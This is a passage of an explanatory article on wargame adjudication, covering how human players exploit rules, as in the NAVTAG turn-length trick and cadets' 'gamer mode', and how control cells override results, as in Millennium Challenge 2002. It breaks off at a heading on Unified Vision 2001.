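# Rule Exploitation and Overruled Results in Wargames, from Human Players to Learning Agents

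## How a wargame decides what happens

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which the players' decisions affect the course of events and no real combat takes place. Armed forces have used wargames since the early nineteenth century to train officers, examine plans and try out new ways of fighting. They range from games that need only a map and a table to ones that occupy hundreds of staff at several sites. All of them need a way to decide what happens when the players act, which wargamers call adjudication. Adjudication can fail when players win through a quirk of the rules that has no counterpart in war, or when the people running the game throw out a result they dislike.

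### The parts of a game

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the research organisation CNA and the US Naval War College of how professional games go wrong, describes the parts of a wargame. The players make the decisions. By convention, Blue is one's own side and Red is the opposing side. The scenario gives the players a starting situation, a mission and the resources to carry it out, and the data include the strength of each force and the terrain. Models, which may be look-up tables, equations or software, turn decisions and data into results. The rules set the order of play and how everyone uses the models.

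Another group, the control cell (also called White), runs the game. Its members translate the players' orders into game terms, stop physically impossible moves, work out results and tell each side roughly what a real commander would learn. The last step is analysis, which Weuve and colleagues compare to writing history. The analyst asks why the players chose as they did, and how much of what followed came from the military problem and how much from the game.

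### One move, from order to outcome

*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes play as a loop. Players study a situation, choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone or something then adjudicates the action, taking into account what the opponent did, and the outcome becomes the next situation.

Suppose Blue wants a ridge that one Red brigade holds. In many board wargames, each unit is a small cardboard counter with three numbers on it, for attack strength, defence strength and movement. Every brigade in this example is marked 5-4-3. Blue writes an order sending two brigades up the ridge. A controller checks that both can reach it this turn, then compares Blue's total attack strength (10) with Red's defence strength (4). The ratio is 2.5 to 1, which the controller rounds down to 2 to 1, as the rules require. The controller then rolls a six-sided die and reads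 the result from a combat results table, here a small one invented for the example.

| Die roll | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker destroyed | Attacker retreats | No change |
| 2 | Attacker retreats | No change | Defender retreats |
| 3 | Attacker retreats | No change | Defender retreats |
| 4 | No change | Defender retreats | Defender retreats |
| 5 | Defender retreats | Defender retreats | Defender destroyed |
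| 6 | Defender retreats | Defender destroyed | Defender destroyed |

Blue needed a 4, 5 or 6 to take the ridge, an even chance, but the die shows a 3, so nothing changes. Blue now has to decide whether to try again. The controller tells Blue that the attack has stalled but perhaps not how badly Red suffered, and the next turn begins.

Software works in much the same way, with finer probabilities. *Adjudication*, a background page for a 2020 US Naval Postgraduate School wargaming course, gives an example in which a shot at a vehicle has a 12% chance of destroying it, a 9% chance of immobilising it, a 14% chance of knocking out its weapons and a 65% chance of doing no serious harm. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.18321 falls between 0.12 and 0.21, so the vehicle can no longer move. A designer can also leave chance out. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires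 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting, and the game scores 25 hits every time. The usual argument for including chance is that no model includes everything that matters in a real battle, and a commander can't foresee all of it either.

### Written rules and the umpire's judgment

The attack on the ridge is an example of rigid adjudication, in which written rules, tables, dice or software determine the outcome. In free adjudication, an umpire decides the outcome by judgment. Both methods come from the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), which began with rules that people came to doubt some decades later.

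That order is partly due to the early designers having started from chess. Johann Hellwig, who taught at the court of Brunswick, published a game for training young officers in 1780. Its pieces moved much like chessmen and took whatever stood in range, as Wintjes (2015) recounts in *Europe's Earliest Kriegsspiel?*. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, whose game the Prussian king sponsored in 1812, called it a version of Hellwig's. It already had many features of a modern professional game. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes two teams sitting in separate rooms and handing written orders to an umpire, who applied the rules and could forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 Reisswitz's son, a lieutenant, replaced the board with an ordinary topographical map and added dice and combat tables. The result of a throw now depended on the number and type of troops, the range and the ground.

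The new tables also rested at least partly on evidence. Wintjes traces them to weapons data that the military reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst published in 1813. The younger Reisswitz also cited test firings, although *Kriegsspieler of the Month* (2022), a short biography, says he may have miscalculated some of the numbers or made them up. Four years after the game came out, a supplement to the rules corrected the values for canister, the artillery's short-range ammunition, because users thought the original tables made it too powerful. The game's early reception was still enthusiastic. After a demonstration in 1824, the chief of the general staff, Karl von Müffling, called it a school for war, and within weeks he had obtained a royal edict for every regiment to buy a set and play regularly in winter, according to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019).

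Officers who had fought real campaigns were more critical. In 1873 Jacob Meckel, a veteran of the war with France, published a systematic list of complaints, which Schuurman summarises. Meckel objected that calculating losses from tables was slow and restricted good umpires without helping poor ones. Worse, the results could be wrong. He imagined three platoons crossing open ground to attack two platoons in a strong position. The attackers lose a third of their men on the way, so they arrive with equal numbers and the table gives them a good chance of winning. Meckel argued that in reality their morale would have broken long before then. The table treated the whole assault as a single calculation and did not account for the effect of the approach on the survivors. Meckel proposed breaking the fight into rounds and letting the umpire choose new odds for each, which was probably more realistic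 but, as Schuurman points out, even slower.

In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a general staff officer, dropped the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. His model was the staff ride, an exercise in which officers took imaginary troops over real ground while an umpire ruled on the results and defended those rulings in the discussion afterwards. Many players had been bending the written rules for years, so Verdy was partly describing existing practice. Another motive for the change was abuse of the rules. *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, the Naval Postgraduate School's history page, describes Kriegsspiel growing steadily more competitive, until many players used and abused the rules to win and tactical reality gave way to the rule book. Meckel had complained mainly about a different fault, bad tables and dull umpires, but an umpire free to ignore the tables can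 deal with either problem.

Under free adjudication, the result depends entirely on the umpire. German writers of the 1870s recognised this, and some thought free games suited the general staff while ordinary regiments were better off with rules. An umpire can handle a move that no designer foresaw and give a more meaningful explanation of a defeat than a casualty count. Free adjudication is also slow, Turnitsa notes, and open to opinion and bias. An umpire may favour a plan, a weapon or a friend, or may defer to rank. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of teaching slides from the UK Defence Academy, lists "Senior Officer Present" among the methods of adjudication, between personal judgment and the expert panel. This discretion makes the umpire in effect another player. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay appended to *Wargame Pathologies*, adds that umpires short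 of time often tell Blue what happened without explaining why, so Blue has to plan its next move using guesswork that no real commander would have faced.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how consistently AI umpires rule with and without a rulebook figure to start from. The umpires ruled on 378 player actions by setting the number that a 20-sided die had to reach, then ruled on the same actions again with the die rolls held fixed. The second ruling changed 3 to 6% of outcomes when the umpires adjusted a figure from a rulebook, and 14 to 16% when they set the figure themselves. These results suggest that a written starting point makes rulings considerably more consistent, though human umpires might vary more or less than the AI systems did, and the experiment could not show which rulings were right.

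Rigid adjudication can be consistent but still inaccurate, because it relies on the earlier judgment of the designer who chose the numbers, and those numbers can become outdated without anyone noticing. Rubel used a computer model, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, to adjudicate a large game among war college students. The officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. Programmers had since updated much of the model, but not that figure. If the officers had not persisted, the error would have passed for a finding about air power.

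Most professional games therefore mix the methods. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a semi-rigid form, in which the rules produce a result that the adjudicator may then modify or overrule, and a consensual form, in which players and adjudicators settle the outcome together. Because the semi-rigid form allows overruling, an adjudicator who overrules a result has broken no rule, and any dispute has to be about whether the reason was good.

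### Three levels of rules

Weuve and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rules, following *Rules of Play*, a game design textbook by Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman. Operational rules are the written instructions a player needs in order to play. Constitutive rules are the formal structure underneath them. Implied rules are the unwritten expectations about fair and sensible play.

Their example is tic-tac-toe. Its operational rules are that players take turns putting an X or an O in a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. In another game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are placed in a grid with the rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. The two games therefore have different operational rules but the same constitutive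 structure, and anyone who can play the first perfectly can do the same in the second. Both also have implied rules, such as taking your turn within a reasonable time. The written rules don't stop a losing player from stalling until the opponent gives up.

The attack on the ridge also has all three levels. The written rule is to add, divide, round down and roll. Underneath, because of the rounding, 8, 9, 10 and 11 points of attack strength are all worth the same against Red's 4, while a twelfth point moves Blue into the next column and raises the chance of taking the ridge from one half to five sixths. Real battles have no such step. A player who notices it might add a two-point bridging unit, which would be of little use in an assault, just to reach twelve. This breaks no operational rule, but it does break the implied rule that officers in a wargame should fight as they would in war. Prussian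 designers cared enough about that rule to insist that their games were for instruction, not for winning.

Weuve and colleagues note that many players, and even some designers, confuse the first two levels. The implied rules, the third level, cause more disputes because nobody has written them down. A Red commander with an unusual plan may sincerely believe it is exactly what a clever enemy would do, while the control cell just as sincerely considers it a trick. Under rigid adjudication, no one enforces the implied rules. A free umpire can enforce them but has to decide what they are, usually mid-game and when one side is already losing.

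### What the game is for

Whether an intervention does harm depends on the purpose of the game. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* distinguishes learning wargames, where players learn through their own decisions, from analytic wargames, where other people learn from the players' decisions. One game can serve both purposes. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used wargames to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys at night. The games led the unit to suspect, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships rather than firing from outside the convoy. The unit also taught the same methods to officers about to go on escort duty. Still, the Ministry of Defence repeats advice from 1966 to pick one main purpose and design the game for it.

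Suppose Red ambushes Blue's fuel convoy on the first morning of a five-day game, stranding Blue's tanks, and the controllers give the fuel back. If the game is meant to teach, this is probably the right call. Forty officers have come to practise moving an armoured division, and they would learn little from four days of waiting. They will still have learned to guard their convoys, provided someone tells them plainly that the ambush worked.

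If the purpose is to analyse a plan, the same decision is much riskier, because the plan's dependence on one convoy may be the most useful finding from the game. The Ministry of Defence uses the term "moderation" for steering a game towards its training objectives or softening extreme results in an analytical one. It warns that moderation can easily push aside important conclusions about how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. The controllers could still restore the fuel and carry on, as long as the analysts record the ambush as the result of the first run and treat the rest as a separate test of how Blue would do if the convoy got through.

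The worst case is a game meant to test a concept, meaning a proposed way of fighting. If the concept is that fast-moving armour no longer needs to guard its supply line, the ambush is evidence against it. Giving the fuel back removes that evidence and lets every later Blue success count in the concept's favour. Money and reputation often depend on the result. Weuve and colleagues list "game validated the concept" as a failure of analysis even for an honest game, because a wargame can raise issues but can't prove that a concept works. Allied Command Transformation likewise holds that wargames are "not validation tools by themselves".

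One response is to remove the umpire. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook*, from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, pairs the testing of a concept or doctrine with rigid rules, realistic data and no arbitration. This prevents anyone from handing back the fuel, but it also prevents anyone from keeping the bridging unit out of the assault. And if the people who wrote the tables already believed in the concept, the numbers will reflect that belief.

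## How players exploit the rules

Rule exploitation means winning through a feature of the game that has no counterpart in real war. Blue did this on a small scale when it added a bridging unit to an assault only to reach twelve points. This isn't cheating, because the player follows every written rule. The exploited feature can be in the software, the combat model, the scoring or the calendar.

### A clue from the clock

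One clear recorded case comes from NAVTAG (Navy Tactical Game), which the US Navy ran on early microcomputers to train officers. Coleman and Johnston's *Application of Commercial Personal Computer Games to Support Naval Training Requirements* describes it as the first computer-based tactical game widely used for training. Players picked orders from menus for American and Soviet ships, submarines and aircraft, and the sides moved in turns.

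A warship uses radar to spot incoming missiles, but an enemy can detect the transmissions and work out where the ship is. With its radar off, the ship is harder to find but may not see an attack until it is too late. A captain has to weigh these risks, usually without knowing whether anyone has fired.

Weuve and colleagues describe in a footnote a naval officer who used the length of turns in the wargame NAVTAG to detect incoming missiles with his radars off. The game normally ran in two-minute turns but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were in the air. When the turns shortened, the officer switched on his radars and fired his own missiles to shoot down the incoming ones.

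The change of pace probably had a sensible purpose. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 36 kilometres in two minutes, so it could travel from beyond the horizon to its target in a single two-minute turn, before the defender could respond. In 30 seconds it covers about nine kilometres. Running the whole game in 30-second turns would have required four times as many turns, with nothing happening in most of them. The mistake was to let a player see the change when his ship, with its radars off, could not detect the reason for it. *Conversations with Wargamers* (Perla and Markowitz, 2009) explains that the 1967 board game *Jutland* also shortens its moves, from hours to a few minutes. But in *Jutland* the change comes only once the fleets are in contact, when both players know that a battle has begun.

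Coleman and Johnston warn that many commercial games include deliberate "cheats", such as unlimited fuel or unbroken sonar contact in water where a real crew would lose the target. They worry about negative training, in which students pick up habits that would hurt them at sea. An instructor can usually turn these cheats off, but NAVTAG's clue was harder to deal with because nobody had put it there as a feature.

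### Gaps in the model

Other exploits depend on errors in the combat model. Frank (2011), in *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming*, describes an example from a course for Swedish cadets, who were playing the commercial computer game *The Operational Art of War*. In a scenario their instructors had built around Monte Cassino in Italy, a NATO force had to push north up the valley, and an opposing force had to stop it.

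Late in one game, two cadets playing against NATO received an artillery battalion as reinforcement and placed it far behind the front. By the next turn, a NATO reconnaissance troop had destroyed it. One of the cadets kicked the table and called the game a joke. A passing instructor said that a single armoured vehicle had apparently wiped out the whole battalion.

The cadet had a point, since the battalion was destroyed every time Frank replayed the turn, too consistently for bad luck to explain. The scenario gave the battalion too few troops to protect its guns. The designers had not expected anyone to attack with a reconnaissance troop, and they had assumed that the artillery would never face direct fire because it could reach nearly the whole map from where it stood.

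Wargamers call this kind of result an artefact. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) defines artefacts as defects in the simulation that corrupt the link between cause and effect. Rubel objects to controllers excusing them as the "fog of war". A real commander may well have bad information or bad luck, but nobody can assume that a misfortune in the game represents either unless the designers built it in.

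An artefact becomes an exploit when a player uses it to win. The NATO cadets may have sent their troop forward without knowing about the gap. But each group played three rounds and changed sides between them, so anyone who noticed the gap could have hunted artillery with scout vehicles in the next round. Similarly, a Red player who knew that the computer model gave Blue's aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night could have moved everything after dark and appeared skilled at night operations.

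A model can shape what players do even when they don't know of a specific fault in it. Weuve and colleagues observe that models draw play towards what they represent well and away from what they represent badly. If a game calculates tank battles in detail but resolves supply with a single die roll, players will tend to look for solutions that involve tanks. This is much harder to spot than a vanished battalion, because each move looks reasonable.

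### The last turn

Most wargames end at a time the players know in advance. Suppose in a one-day game Blue scores 10 points for each objective it holds at the end, minus 0.1 point for each per cent of its force lost. With a sound plan, Blue holds two objectives, loses 20% of its force and scores 20 − 2 = 18. If it instead rushes on the last turn, it holds three, loses 70% and scores 30 − 7 = 23, but is left too weak to hold all three the next day.

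The obvious fix is to penalize losses more heavily. The table shows how that affects the two plans and a third, in which Blue stays on one objective it held from the start and loses nobody.

| Penalty per 1% lost | Sit still | Sound plan | Last-turn rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 18 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8 | −12 |

At a penalty of 0.1, an extra objective is worth as much as the entire force, so the rush outscores the sound plan. Above 0.2, the sound plan scores higher than the rush. Above 0.5, Blue does best by refusing to fight, which is no more useful to a trainer than the rush. A penalty between 0.2 and 0.5 ranks these three plans sensibly, but a player may think of another plan that it ranks badly.

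The other repair is to let the next day affect the score. Suppose that holding each objective against the next day's counter-attack takes a quarter of Blue's original force. After the rush, Blue has 30% left, enough for one objective, and its score drops to 10 − 7 = 3. After the sound plan, it has 80% left and keeps both objectives, so it still scores 18. (Both figures ignore losses on the second day, which would lower them further.) If the players know only that a second day has some chance *q* of happening, the rush scores 23 − 20*q* on average, which is below 18 when *q* exceeds one quarter. The rush is therefore the better choice only when the players are fairly sure that the game is about to stop.

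Rubel argues that players are more aggressive than real commanders partly because nothing follows the end of the game. The Monte Cassino scenario had the same weakness. NATO's attack was supposed to prepare for a later advance on Rome, but the cadets' game stopped after eight turns, and they never played that advance. A NATO team could have ruined its battalion to clear the valley without having to explain how it would reach Rome.

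### Costs outside the score

Even without a fixed end, a game leaves out much of what makes commanders careful. Most obviously, nobody dies. Rubel adds that a player commanding a whole campaign has no subordinates screaming at him for putting them in needless danger. He writes that in Cold War games, Blue players commonly lost their amphibious groups, the ships carrying the landing force, by leaving them in exposed positions. Those players were careless and gained nothing from it, but a player who sees that exposing ships carries no penalty until someone sinks them can exploit the omission deliberately, by leaving valuable ships as bait or sending them unescorted to save time.

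Political consequences are easier to exploit because designers often leave them unwritten. Weuve and colleagues give the example of a player who wins by starting a global war. His written objective is to defeat one country, which he does. The designers didn't write that he must also avoid bringing in a much bigger one, because they took that for common sense. The risk is greater when junior officers play senior roles, because they tend to concentrate on the fighting they know. Hobby games can deliberately reward a similar trade-off. In some games about the Second World War, the German player wins if Berlin holds out until October 1945, whatever has happened to the rest of Germany by then.

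Rubel's account of the Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000 shows how an omission of this kind can lead to an unsupported finding. The scenario put Blue on the brink of war, where it had to decide quickly in the first exchanges to avoid terrible casualties. In reality, a pre-emptive attack would have needed approval from the national leadership. In the game, a small group of experts in the control cell played that leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to keep things moving. They made quick, aggressive decisions, and Blue struck first and won an overwhelming victory. The analysis credited the result to fast, networked command and judged such command very valuable. Rubel objects that the political context was too unrealistic to support any such conclusion. The Blue players had taken an option that the game made easy, though not necessarily with any intent to exploit it.

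### Knowing the timetable

Players can also exploit knowledge of the schedule, although actual cases are much less well documented than NAVTAG. Rubel's essay in *Wargame Pathologies* contrasts chess, which continues until checkmate, with large military games, which last for a set time, perhaps three days or two weeks, because the players' time is expensive. The opportunity arises because the sponsor still wants to see every phase, so the game director usually skips ahead when play falls behind.

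An attentive player can use knowledge of how the exercise is planned, which no enemy commander would have. If the programme lists an amphibious landing for Wednesday, Red can guess that it should watch the beaches that day. A player who knows that the sponsor needs a third phase can take large risks in the first, because an early defeat is unlikely to end the game.

Jumps in game time are especially easy to exploit. Perla and Markowitz repeat a story that Major General Charles Link of the US Air Force liked to tell about a large computer-driven game. One evening the air players told the controllers to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. By the time the players returned, the controllers had moved the game forward several weeks. The enemy had completely changed its line of advance towards the capital, and Blue's aircraft had spent all that time bombing empty positions. The controllers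 were at fault in that case, because they followed the last order to the letter. But some games jump on a regular schedule. Under a method called "sprint and drift", which the Naval War College once used, play ran close to real time during the working day and then covered several days overnight. An opponent who knew this could save any large movement for the evening, when Blue's commanders had gone home and could not react.

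Exercises with real ships have a milder form of the problem. As CIMSEC's *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* explains, they exist mainly to train people and units and to practise procedures, so something has to happen while the ships are out. A crew on a five-day anti-submarine exercise can therefore be fairly sure that a submarine is nearby, while a crew on an ordinary patrol doesn't know whether there is one and has to stay alert through weeks when nothing happens.

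### Five types of player

Weuve and colleagues draw on Salen and Zimmerman's game design textbook to describe which players exploit the rules. The textbook's chapter *Breaking the Rules* sorts players by how closely they follow the rules, how much they want to win and how fully they adopt the "lusory attitude", a willingness to accept a game's limits for the sake of playing it.

| Type | Written rules | Implied rules | Interest in winning |
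|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Keeps them | Keeps them | Ordinary |
| Dedicated | Keeps them and studies them closely | Keeps them | Strong |
| Unsportsmanlike | Keeps them | Breaks some | Strong |
| Cheat | Breaks them in secret | Breaks them | Strong |
| Spoil-sport | Ignores them | Ignores them | None |

A cheat breaks the rules secretly because he accepts their authority. A spoil-sport rejects that authority and may ruin the game for everyone. Weuve and colleagues think outright cheating is rare in professional military games, although bored players can stop participating meaningfully and lead others to do the same.

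Exploits come mostly from dedicated players and unsportsmanlike ones. Both may use what Weuve and colleagues call a "degenerative strategy" (the textbook's word is "degenerate"), a way of playing that wins every time, usually because of a flaw in the design. Most of the cases here don't meet that definition if it is taken literally. Weuve and colleagues use the NAVTAG officer's trick as their example, but he could still lose if enough missiles got through his defences. They also note that the flaw may once have looked like a necessary simplification, as the changing turns in NAVTAG probably did.

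Observers often can't tell a dedicated player from an unsportsmanlike one by their moves. *Breaking the Rules* gives the example of *Pac-Man*, an arcade game in which players found they could memorise a route through the maze instead of reacting to the ghosts that chased them. Some people thought this spoiled the game, but the players who did it thought it was a better and more demanding way to play. The NAVTAG officer might have said the same about his own play, depending on what he thought he was there to practise.

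A player can also change from one type to another within a single game, so it is worth asking what causes the change.

### Gamer mode

In *Gaming the Game* (2012), Anders Frank studied cadets playing a classroom wargame designed to teach ground tactics. He proposed the term "gamer mode" for an attitude he saw in them, in which players do whatever is best for winning, even when it is worse for learning. The cadets moved in and out of gamer mode in every session he analysed, and they did not understand the wargame in the way their instructors expected.

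The 2011 study describes a player in gamer mode as someone who accepts the game's goals and rules but no longer cares what they represent. Such a player moves units in ways that win without considering what those moves would mean in a war. Frank's doctoral thesis, *Gamer Mode* (2015), traces the problem to the fact that games are both systems of rules and fictions. Players can attend to the rules, the fiction or both, and military teaching suffers when they attend only to the rules.

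Players may start exploiting the rules after the game produces a result they can't believe. In the case of the artillery battalion, Frank worried that cadets who see the game produce nonsense may stop treating it as a picture of war. If that is right, a bad model both creates the loophole and gives players an excuse to use it.

The 2011 study was designed to look for such moments. Its 81 cadets, 73 men and eight women aged 22 to 36, played for three days during an eight-week course in war science. After planning the operation on paper maps, they played in teams of two or three, with 15 minutes for each turn, while cameras and screen recorders captured more than 440 hours of video. Frank skipped the first round, when beginners' mistakes were likely, and looked for games in which at least one unit had been completely destroyed. From these he chose five sessions for close study, with 11 cadets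 and 20 hours of recordings. Small surprises occurred in all five, but no more than three events caused an intense argument and a visible change in behaviour.

Frank picked games in which a surprise was likely, so these numbers don't measure how common such events are, but they show in detail how a disputed result affects the people at the table. The 2012 finding is more worrying for instructors because gamer mode appeared in every session analysed. But cadets competing on a course may behave differently from senior officers testing a war plan, who have reputations to protect and may get only one chance to play.

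Familiarity with a game also seems to encourage players to exploit its rules. Terry Heuring of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, described a "video-game effect" to Perla and Markowitz. In his experience with the computer wargame *NetStrike*, players at first wanted a realistic operation, but once they had played the game through, they wanted to win by whatever means. This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it makes sense because new players have to rely on what they know about war, while experienced players can also use what they know about the game.

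How players use that knowledge depends on what the game rewards. Frank blames gamer mode partly on the goals that designers set, which can tempt players into being too aggressive. Coleman and Johnston cite research showing that specific, challenging goals affect performance much more than vague ones, and they count this as an advantage of computer games, which award points. But it helps only if the points reward the right thing. In the earlier example, many players will pursue the specific goal of 23 points over the vague goal of "fight sensibly and look after your force".

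### Telling an exploit from a surprise

When a player wins with a strange move, the winner often argues that a real enemy might do the same, while the loser argues that it worked only because of the game. It helps to ask whether the move would still work if the model were corrected, where "model" includes the clock, the scoring and the schedule as well as the combat tables. This test follows from the definition of validity that Weuve and colleagues take from the wargame designer Peter Perla. Under that definition, a game is valid to the extent that its process and results represent real problems instead of artificial ones that only the game creates.

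The NAVTAG trick fails the test because it depends on the player seeing the turns change length. Without that warning, the missiles arrive while his radars are still off. The last-turn rush also fails once the game runs for another day. The night attacks on convoys that the Western Approaches Tactical Unit worked out pass easily. They surprised people, but they didn't depend on any quirk of the unit's game, and real German submarines were already making them.

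The test is most useful when a move is part exploit and part good idea. Blue's bridging unit raised the chance of taking the ridge from one half to five sixths, a gain of one third. If the designer removes the rounding, odds of 2.5 to 1 fall halfway between the columns for 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. Blue's original ten points then give a chance of two thirds, and the bridging unit adds only one sixth, so half of its value came from the rounding. The rest disappears if the designer also decides that bridging engineers add nothing to an assault. Bringing more strength before attacking is still a sensible idea after both corrections.

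The reconnaissance troop's success was also only partly unrealistic. With proper protection around the guns, a single vehicle should no longer destroy a battalion every time. But raiding artillery behind the front is a real tactic, and a scout who finds guns with no infantry nearby should do a lot of damage. The cadets on the losing side would have been wrong to conclude that artillery in the rear needs no guards.

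Players can also exploit an opponent's temper. Edwards's essay *Gaming the Game*, which shares its title with Frank's article, recalls a fencing match against a faster, more skilful opponent with a short temper. Edwards set out to annoy him. The opponent threw down his sword, and the referee gave him a red card, one step short of losing the match. His efforts to stay calm then spoiled his concentration, and Edwards took more points before losing narrowly. The red card depended on the penalty rules, but the loss of concentration would have helped Edwards without them and would probably help in a real fight.

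The test is hard to apply because someone has to decide what the corrected model looks like, and the losing player has a stake in that decision. The best-known dispute of this kind is over Red's attack on the Blue fleet in the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. A proposed correction should therefore name a specific fault and rest on evidence that doesn't come from the disputed result. Correcting the night-time figure for Blue's aircraft meets that standard, because the figure was out of date and would have been wrong whoever was winning. The objection that "no real enemy would do that" doesn't meet it. The correction should also apply to both sides, since a fault that helped Red may have helped Blue earlier in the game. When a game concerns weapons that don't exist yet, there may be no evidence either way, and then nobody knows whether the move was an exploit.

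Some players would reject the distinction between exploits and intended moves. *How Far Should You Go to Win?*, an essay on competitive video games, argues that an expert should exploit bugs and need not guess which moves the designer intended. This is reasonable for video games such as *Pac-Man*, which don't simulate anything real. If enough people play a game, they may also find ways to counter an exploit. *Breaking the Rules* describes strategy games in which one player's seemingly unbeatable trick leads others to invent counters, until several styles of play compete. Professional wargames rarely reach that point, because most are played only once, as Rubel points out. An exploit may therefore decide the game before anyone can find a counter, and the result then goes into a report about war.

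### Loopholes as training

Letting players hunt for loopholes has a reasonable defence. Tom Allen, who directed the simulation centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, agreed with Heuring that players become fixed on winning, but he pointed out that real war has no rules and that players start to behave accordingly. He thought this might be an admirable competitive spirit, though perhaps at odds with the purpose of the exercise. An officer's habit of looking for weak points in any system, including a training game, could be valuable against an enemy's air defences or supply network.

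*To Learn or not to Learn* (2022) follows the philosopher John Dewey in separating the experience of playing an educational wargame from the reflection afterwards. It argues that the behaviour instructors usually try to suppress is harmless or even desirable during the game, provided that players change to a different frame of mind in the debrief. A cadet absorbed in winning is engaged in the game, and he can learn afterwards what was wrong with how he won.

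Frank's observations of cadets offer some support. Drawing on the sociologist Sherry Turkle, he says people can accept a simulation on its own terms, reject it, or question its assumptions. Those who reject it learn very little. But Frank found that surprising results could also make cadets keen to work out the cause, which led them to examine their own beliefs about warfare as well as the game's. He observed this in conversation and did not test whether those cadets later commanded any better. The benefit also depended on people noticing the odd result and arguing about it.

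That condition matters because an exploit usually works best when nobody else notices it. The NAVTAG officer found and exploited a regular pattern in his opponent's system, which is a real military skill. But a captain at sea has to decide when to switch on the radar without knowing whether anything is coming, and the officer avoided that decision each time he used the trick. If he explained it to his instructors, they could repair the game and everyone would learn something. Otherwise, he got better at NAVTAG, and his scores gave the Navy a false picture of how well he could defend a ship.

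## How the control cell overrides a result

A player's exploit can put a false result into the record of a wargame. The control cell can do the same much more easily because its members write the record. An override is their decision to replace, cancel or pre-empt the result that adjudication or free play would have produced. Because the same act may correct a mistake in the game, keep a day of training from being lost or protect a plan from an unfavorable result, it helps to look at the acts before the motives.

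### Five ways to lose an ambush

If the controllers don't want Red's ambush of the fuel convoy to stop Blue's tanks, they have at least five ways to get rid of it. The table lists them, starting with the most visible.

| Override | What the controllers do | What enters the record | What the record loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring lost forces | Give Blue its fuel back | An ambush, then a Blue advance | How Blue would have coped without fuel |
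| Changing a loss figure | Enter a fifth of the fuel as lost, not all of it | A minor ambush | The size of the defeat |
| Forbidding a move | Tell Red to leave the convoy alone | A quiet morning | Red's plan, and whether Blue was ready for it |
| Skipping time | Resume on the fourth day with the tanks in position | A gap | Every decision that either side would have made in the gap |
| Assuming success beforehand | Write into the scenario that Blue's supply line is secure | A fact about the setting | The question of whether it is secure |

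Controllers can't easily hide that they have restored lost forces, since the players have usually seen the loss. Japanese officers restored forces in 1942, when they returned carriers to play after they had been sunk in the rehearsal for Midway. Suppose an ambush that deprives Blue of fuel succeeds in six games out of ten, and Blue wins 80% of games when it has fuel and 10% when it doesn't. Blue's overall chance of winning is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. If the controllers restore the fuel every time, the record still shows the ambushes, but Blue never has to fight without fuel and wins 80% of the games. That figure measures only how well Blue does when it has fuel, and anyone who takes it for the plan's chance of success will overestimate that chance by a factor of about two.

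A changed loss figure is harder to spot, because only someone who saw the original can tell. The error also spreads, since every later calculation starts from the false number. In the assault on the ridge, two brigades gave Blue ten points of attack strength and an even chance of taking it. If Red had destroyed one brigade the day before, Blue would have five points, odds of 1 to 1 and one chance in three. A controller who lists the dead brigade as "damaged, still fighting" restores the even chance. If Blue then takes the ridge, the log shows an ordinary successful assault. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded Red in Millennium Challenge 2002, complained in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that the controllers had worked out Blue's ship losses backwards, from the number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

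When the controllers forbid a move, there is no result to alter. Blue's officers see no attack and may conclude that their guards kept the road safe. Controllers are supposed to stop physically impossible moves, but the record doesn't show whether they stopped a move because it was impossible or because it was inconvenient. They may also forbid a move for reasons unrelated to war. According to Van Riper, the controllers refused to let terrorists shoot down one of Blue's transport aircraft because the computer processing Blue's deployment was short of memory, and nobody could stop or change the run.

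A jump in the game clock from Monday to Thursday is obvious, but it doesn't visibly remove a result, because nobody had played those days yet. To work out where each side now stands, the controllers have to assume many decisions that the players never made. Rubel writes that the game then becomes a kind of story told by the umpires. Suppose Blue sends one fuel convoy each day and Red has a 20% chance of catching each one. All three get through only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If the controllers resume play with every Blue tank fuelled, they have decided an uncertain outcome in Blue's favour, probably without noticing that it was uncertain.

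An override is hardest to find when success is assumed before play begins, because a reader can check every ruling made during play and find nothing wrong. Rubel calls a common form of this a "hand wave", in which umpires let something happen without working out whether it could. For example, they might assume that a Marine brigade can join its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that it can. He accepts hand waves in games about future forces, where some assumptions are unavoidable, if someone keeps close track of them. Otherwise, he warns, senior readers of the report are unlikely to notice which findings depend on them.

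### Unified Vision 2001

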